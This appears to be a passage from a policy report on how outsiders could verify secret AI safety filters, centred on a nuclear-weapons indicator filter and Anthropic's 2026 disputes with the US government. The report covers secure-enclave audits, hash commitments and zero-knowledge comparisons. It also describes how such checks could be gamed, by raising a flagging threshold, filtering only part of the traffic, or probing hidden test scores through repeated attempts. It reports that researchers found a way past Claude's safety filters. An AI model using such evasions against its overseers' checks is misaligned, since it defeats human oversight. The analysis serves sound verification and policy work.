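NNSA could add a long random string to its indicator list and publish a hash of the result. The random string would prevent anyone from using the hash to guess the list's contents. If a question arose later about which list the filter had used, an auditor with access could hash the stored copy and compare it with the published hash. A match would show the public that nobody had secretly replaced the list, but not whether the list was any good.

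### A secret test and a secret model

A hidden test normally exposes either the questions or the model. If an evaluator sends questions to a company's model, the company can read them. If the company sends its model to the evaluator, it risks losing its most valuable property. A secure enclave can avoid both problems. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

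Enclaves rely on attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software and signs the results. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with those of the expected software.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used this to bring a private test and a private model together:

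1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The renter can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
3. Each side uploads its secrets in encrypted form, the owner its model and the evaluator its questions.
4. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret portions blacked out. Software verifies that the hidden portions use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
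5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Google worked with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, to try the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions, some of them about nuclear hazards, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. The trial tested a model's responses rather than a filter, and the paper describes the arrangement but doesn't give the scores.

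The trial also fell short of the design in important ways. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too difficult to rewrite, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company whose model was being tested also vouched for the equipment.

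Trask and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot in 2024 by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot showed that the software worked, but neither side had a valuable secret at risk.

A test of this kind can establish a score, but users also need to know that the company hasn't changed the model since. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to connect the two:

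1. If necessary, the provider makes a smaller version of its model inside an enclave, which certifies that the small version came from the large one.
2. An enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the result.
3. When someone uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the record. It then signs a statement connecting the model, the audit result, the user's question and the answer.

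Their prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about two words a second or less, while a graphics processor ran it more than a hundred times faster. The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for an ordinary processor with no enclave. The paper's price table implies about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12 for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process). Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. A filter can also be much smaller than the model it protects, which would make it cheaper to run this way.

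For a nuclear filter, the signed record would have to include the threshold for flagging a conversation. Otherwise the company could keep the same filter and raise the threshold until it flagged almost nothing. The record would also have to show that conversations passed through the filter, because even a good filter misses most of the conversations it is meant to catch if it runs on only 1% of the traffic. Each update would need a new audit, and updates can be frequent. Anthropic reported that it could train a new version of its chemical and biological filters in 30 to 40 minutes.

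The most useful hidden questions would contain Restricted Data, which stays classified even when encrypted, so NNSA would probably insist on running the test in a government cloud. The enclave would then mainly protect the company's filter from the officials, and only the score would leave the enclave.

Even a score could reveal information about the hidden questions if the company repeated the test. Suppose a filter gets 181 of 200 hidden questions right. The company changes how it treats a single topic, tries again and gets 179. It has learned that the test contains questions on that topic and that its old treatment of the topic was better. Bricman describes the same weakness in any scheme that reveals only the number of correct answers. The government could round the scores and limit the number of attempts, but then it could not test every update.

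Enclaves could also make the public test work when the filter flags questions without telling the user. Outsiders would publish 1,000 harmless questions. The company would run them through the attested filter and release only the total number flagged, and nobody would need a security clearance.

All of these schemes depend on the chip's manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid that. A device on the network connection hashes everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers. Inspectors can later rerun a sample of the work elsewhere and compare the hashes, which would differ if the operator had secretly used another program. Hashing the traffic in small pieces means storing a great many hashes. But if a single hash covered a month of traffic, inspectors would have to recompute the whole month to check it. The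 method would help establish which program was running, but inspectors would need access to the conversations they reran.

### Fingerprints of illegal images

Technology companies have used secret criteria on private data before. Child-safety organisations compile fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, and online services compare users' pictures with them. These fingerprints are hashes that change little when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. The lists are secret, partly because an offender who had one could check which images would go undetected if shared.

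In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to make the comparison on users' own devices when they uploaded photos to iCloud, using an encrypted list that users could not read. Civil society groups feared that governments would force companies to add other material, such as political images, and users would have had no way to notice (Scheffler and Mayer 2023). This dispute over what the list should cover resembles Stephenson's concern about trust in the people who choose the nuclear indicators.

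Apple planned to include only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied independently. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), it also promised to publish a hash of the encrypted list with each version of its operating systems, so users could confirm that everyone had the same list. Human reviewers would check matches before Apple reported anyone. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

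A two-country rule, under which the filter would use only entries on both countries' lists, is possible for nuclear weapons because the United States already shares some weapons information with Britain. An entry that one agency had added for its own convenience would probably not appear on the other's list. But the rule would reduce coverage. If each list independently covered 90% of the dangerous information, the shared entries would cover 81%, and a filter that detected 94.8% of what they covered would catch about 77%. Combining the lists would cover 99% and catch about 94%, but would let either country add whatever it liked. Apple's rule suits cases where wrongful additions are the main worry.

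Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed cryptographic methods that would let the public check three things about such a system. Each has a possible counterpart for a nuclear filter:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list. Cleared auditors could likewise sign the hash of the indicator list, so that the public would know which version they had approved.
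- The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. For a nuclear filter, it could prove that a particular harmless question is not flagged. That is weaker evidence, because a filter generalises and might flag the same question in other words.
- Users eventually find out about false matches. A company could tell users months later that it had wrongly flagged a conversation. This would expose silent mistakes, but it would also gradually show where the guard bands are, and it could include only the mistakes that reviewers had recognised.

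Scheffler and colleagues write that trust in the list and trust in the software "cannot be fully resolved by technology alone". The problem remains when companies extend the method beyond images. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) presents protocols for other objects, including web addresses and documents, but a "remote enforcer" still supplies the information about what is harmful.

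The nuclear case is harder because judging an indicator takes a good deal of knowledge about weapons, while an approved reviewer can tell whether an image belongs on the list by looking at it.

### Warheads and templates

Arms-control inspectors have a stricter version of the problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads, the inspectors need to know that the objects the country presents are real warheads, but it cannot let them see the design.

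Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed to use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number:

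1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair get the same large, random number of marbles.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts those two buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

Bob never learns how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets, the chance that Bob left that pair for last would have been only one in ten.

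With warheads, radiographic images take the place of the marbles. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe a version with sealed envelopes. The host country exposes two films to the negative image of a warhead and seals each in an envelope. The inspector randomly matches the objects to the envelopes, and they expose the films again. If an object matches its negative, the two images cancel out and leave an even grey. A host that prepared a different negative to suit a fake would have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and a more than 99% chance after seven rounds. With 26 objects and 26 films, a single fake would be caught 96% of the time in one round.

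*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) suggests that its technique could also be useful for comparing confidential data. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the technique by comparing real objects.

Specialists at Sandia and Los Alamos examined the proposal in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice but noted that the method proves only that objects are alike. To prove that they are warheads, the inspector needs a template, an object she already knows is genuine. They wrote that this "essentially pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere". Without a template, a set of identical empty containers could pass.

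An inspector could take the template from a deployed missile, since a country presumably would not arm its missiles with fakes, and then guard the template continuously. *Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, 2018) replaces the stored object's measurements with a card whose hash everyone can see, but inspectors still validate the card against a "trusted reference item".

Two other findings of the Sandia panel apply to filters. The first is that a failed comparison leaves part of the secret image on the film, so the host has the most to lose when a test goes wrong. NNSA would face a similar problem if it had to explain why a filter failed a classified test. The second is that the verifier in a standard zero-knowledge proof cannot use it to convince anyone else, because other people cannot tell whether the verifier and the prover invented the exchange. Treaty partners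 want to convince third parties, and so would a company whose filter had passed a private test, so an attested record is more useful to the public than such a proof.

For a nuclear filter, the indicator list serves as the template. A cryptographic proof could show that the filter follows the list on every hidden question without revealing the list or the questions. But the proof would be just as valid if the list contained a mistyped entry. Someone who knows about both weapons and the people who might want them has to judge whether the list describes the real danger.

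### What each method can establish

| Method | Identity | Score | Scope | Coverage | Use on a nuclear filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public harmless questions | No, though a sudden change in refusals is a clue | False positives only, if blocking is visible | Partly | No | No published test known |
| Cleared audit | Only if auditors can match their copy to the running filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the auditors' judgement goes | NNSA reviewed Anthropic's test results; no independent audit known |
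| Redacted report | On the company's word | On the company's word | Partly | Shows the reasoning, with gaps | Published for wider safeguards, with only chemical and biological test results |
| Hashed answer key | No | No; it tests the model's knowledge | No | No | Proposed for AI models |
| Attested audit | Yes, if the filter also runs in attested hardware | Yes | Only for the questions in the test | No | Tried on AI models, once with some nuclear questions |
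| Certified secret list | For the list only | No | Yes, if the certifiers are independent | Only on the certifiers' word | Proposed for image matching |
| Comparison with a template | Yes, if the template is the tested filter | No | No | No | Demonstrated on physical objects |

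## Dependence on government: ageing lists, broken partnerships and secret standards

An auditor who approved NNSA's indicator list in August 2025 would have judged it against the AI models, published literature and users of that month, all of which have since changed. A company can run a filter for years without further help from the government, but only people with access to the classified information can tell whether its list still covers the conversations it should flag.

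### How a list goes out of date

NNSA based its indicators partly on tests that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic has released at least five major models since it announced the filter. If the 2024 models failed at some calculation, the testers had little reason to list requests for it, but a newer model might do it easily. People also use the models differently now. Instead of asking a question and reading the answer, someone can give an AI agent a folder of files and tell it to fix the program inside. That conversation may barely mention the topics on a list written for questions and answers.

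With a list that covers 90% of dangerous conversations, the filter catches about 85% of them. If a tenth of the covered conversations shift to unlisted subjects each year, the share caught falls to 77% after one year, 69% after two and 62% after three. In a test drawn from the list, the filter would still catch 94.8% of dangerous conversations.

A list can also become too broad. After the government declassifies a fact, an entry that used to protect it only blocks students. The company can read the announcement, but it may not know which entry protected the fact, because officials word the entries to hide what they protect.

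The company can notice some kinds of ageing. It can see when users start asking about nuclear weapons in new ways, as they did during the events in the Middle East, and users may complain if the filter blocks too much. But it gets no such sign when the list is missing a subject.

Revisions can reveal secrets too. Suppose a hobbyist's website prints a firing temperature for the blue glaze, and the government removes the kiln entry from its list the following week. Everyone who holds the list can guess that the website was right, although the no-comment policy forbids officials from confirming it. The government would do better to revise the list on fixed dates and make many changes at once, even if that leaves known mistakes in place for months.

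Anyone who keeps old versions can also compare them. Suppose the tile process has a secret temperature of 730 degrees, and the government picks a new guard band at random for each version, so that the entry could be "above" any figure from 400 to 730. No figure is higher than the secret, so the highest one so far is the closest to it. On average, it is 165 degrees below the secret after one version, 66 after four and 30 after ten. The government can avoid this by changing an entry only when the secret or the danger has changed.

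### The February 2026 order

Only NNSA could keep Anthropic's list up to date, but about six months after the announcement, Anthropic and the government had an unrelated dispute over military use of Claude. The company would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk.

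A week later, Salem quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". This appears to be NNSA's last public statement on the matter, and the department has not announced the outcome of its review. The wording fits NNSA's tests of Claude in a government cloud better than it fits the filter, which Anthropic runs on its own servers with the government's advice. An official could have argued that the order allowed NNSA to go on correcting labels, but it would have been risky to argue that so soon.

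The courts have since split over the dispute. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the ban with a preliminary injunction, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the two main rulings that followed. On 27 August, Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation under one statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a second, more broadly worded statute. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist,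 Anthropic expands US government AI deal* had found no further ruling by the end of the month.

NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the appeals ruling does not in itself prevent it from testing Claude. Civilian agencies have used Claude more since February. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), which announced a government-wide discount on 27 October, their usage grew about 20-fold in a year, though nobody has independently verified this figure. Anthropic has also pledged $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, according to the company's *Partnerships* page.

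Relations with the department have evidently improved, but this doesn't show whether nuclear red-teaming of Claude ever stopped or has resumed. The October agreement covers unclassified work. In June, NNSA opened a cloud for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It would be a natural place to red-team a model, but its existence doesn't show that anyone is testing Claude there. No public source appears to show whether NNSA has revised the indicator list since August 2025. Until either side reports a revision, outsiders should assume that the list has not changed since the announcement.

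### What a break would end

If NNSA withdrew, the classified tests would stop at once, because Anthropic cannot run them itself. Any models Anthropic released after that would not have been through these tests. Anthropic would also lose NNSA's corrections to its labels.

If Anthropic lost its nuclear advisers, the filter would keep running. Anthropic could still retrain it, correct places where it misapplied the list, and dismiss false flags after a big news story. Part of the risk is that the filter would still pass its tests, and neither users nor engineers would notice a difference on the first day.

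Anthropic might also have to give up the list. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the terms on which the company holds it. If NNSA has the right to recall the list, the two would have to decide whether Anthropic could keep a filter built from it.

An agency can suddenly lose access to a model it wants to keep. In May 2026 the White House chief of staff personally approved an arrangement to keep supplying Anthropic's models to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The agency reportedly needed a model that would run on its older chips. By late June the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

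A company in this position cannot get the same help elsewhere. Britain has weapons specialists, but they are bound by their own secrecy laws and by agreements with the United States. NNSA could reduce the risk by maintaining one list for the whole industry, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, so that a dispute with one company would not stop the list from being updated. But any mistake or unnecessary entry would then affect every major AI model.

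### A secret standard for testing models

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created another secret standard for AI, this time mainly for hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) sets out how it is meant to work:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability.
2. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that is still in development.
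3. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer may give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

The scheme is voluntary, and the government gets no power under it to block a release.

The agencies had 60 days to write the detailed framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it was finished. Officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They also withheld the measures that the tests use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still confidential in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Center for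 Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had written to the White House asking for its release. It does not appear to have been released by late October.

The White House has not explained the secrecy, but there are good reasons to hide parts of such a framework. If the test questions were public, they would soon end up in training data, and a high score would mean little. Publishing a hacking test built on real, unpatched software flaws would help attackers. A developer who knew the exact threshold might tune a model to score just below it.

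Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the public has "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". Customers cannot find out what the model was tested for or how well it did, though they may find his statement reassuring.

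An unpublished standard can have serious consequences, as Anthropic found ten days after the order. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safety filters on Claude Fable 5, and the NSA agreed that it worked. eWeek reports that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow. Because it could not check every user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

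Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations, citing "significant progress" on the risks. According to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), it was not yet clear which safeguards Anthropic had changed. John Coleman, of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked those organisations. By 1 July the Commerce Department was preparing to lift the remaining controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). A rival company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not have looked up how strong its filters had to be.

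There are good reasons to keep the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, secret, but those reasons do not cover the list of subjects tested, the consequences of a bad result, or the procedure for disputing one. Nuclear secrecy law already makes this distinction, since Part 1045 is public and many classification guides are not. The White House could likewise publish its framework and keep the benchmark classified, and NNSA could publish rules for the indicator list.

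### What could keep a list to weapons

An official may be blamed for a disaster after leaving a dangerous subject off a secret list, but will probably never hear about an unnecessary addition. A list can therefore grow even if everyone acts in good faith. It might begin with bomb design, then expand to stolen radioactive material, power station security and finally accidents at weapons plants. Each addition would have some connection to the last, but the public has every right to discuss accidents.

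Secrecy law offers limited protection against this because it restricts what the government may keep secret, while an indicator list is advice about what a private company should flag. The Atomic Energy Act confines Restricted Data to three subjects, and Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify other information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But an official can add a well-known subject to an indicator list without classifying anything.

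The First Amendment limits government pressure on companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike, though they may try to persuade them. To rely on that ruling, a user would have to show that government pressure, and not the company's own judgement, had led to the refusal. In the same year, the court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about officials' contacts with social media companies, because they could not show such a link. Those plaintiffs had at least obtained some of the officials' emails, whereas a Claude user cannot see the list.

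Anthropic's staff can see the list, which is probably the strongest protection at present. An engineer who found an entry on plant accidents could ask what it was for, and the company could decline to include it in the filter. If the government had trained the filter itself, nobody at the company could spot such an entry. Anthropic has also shown that it will refuse a government demand even when the consequences are severe.

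Other companies may draw the opposite lesson from that. The appeals court's majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, in the statute's sense, by training restrictions into Claude, and that the company's motives did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked. The case did not concern the nuclear filter, but a company with large federal contracts might hesitate to annoy an agency over one more entry on a list.

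NNSA and a company could write the permitted scope into their agreement and publish that clause. Such limits are possible even in secret work, since the NSA contract that The Decoder described reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data. The agreement could also require NNSA to review each entry every two years, which would help keep the list current. An overdue entry should stay in force until someone reviews it, because otherwise the list would gradually empty if the partnership broke down. NNSA could also publish the number of entries added, renewed and dropped each year. If the total rose from 40 to 400, Congress would know to ask why, even though the entries were secret.
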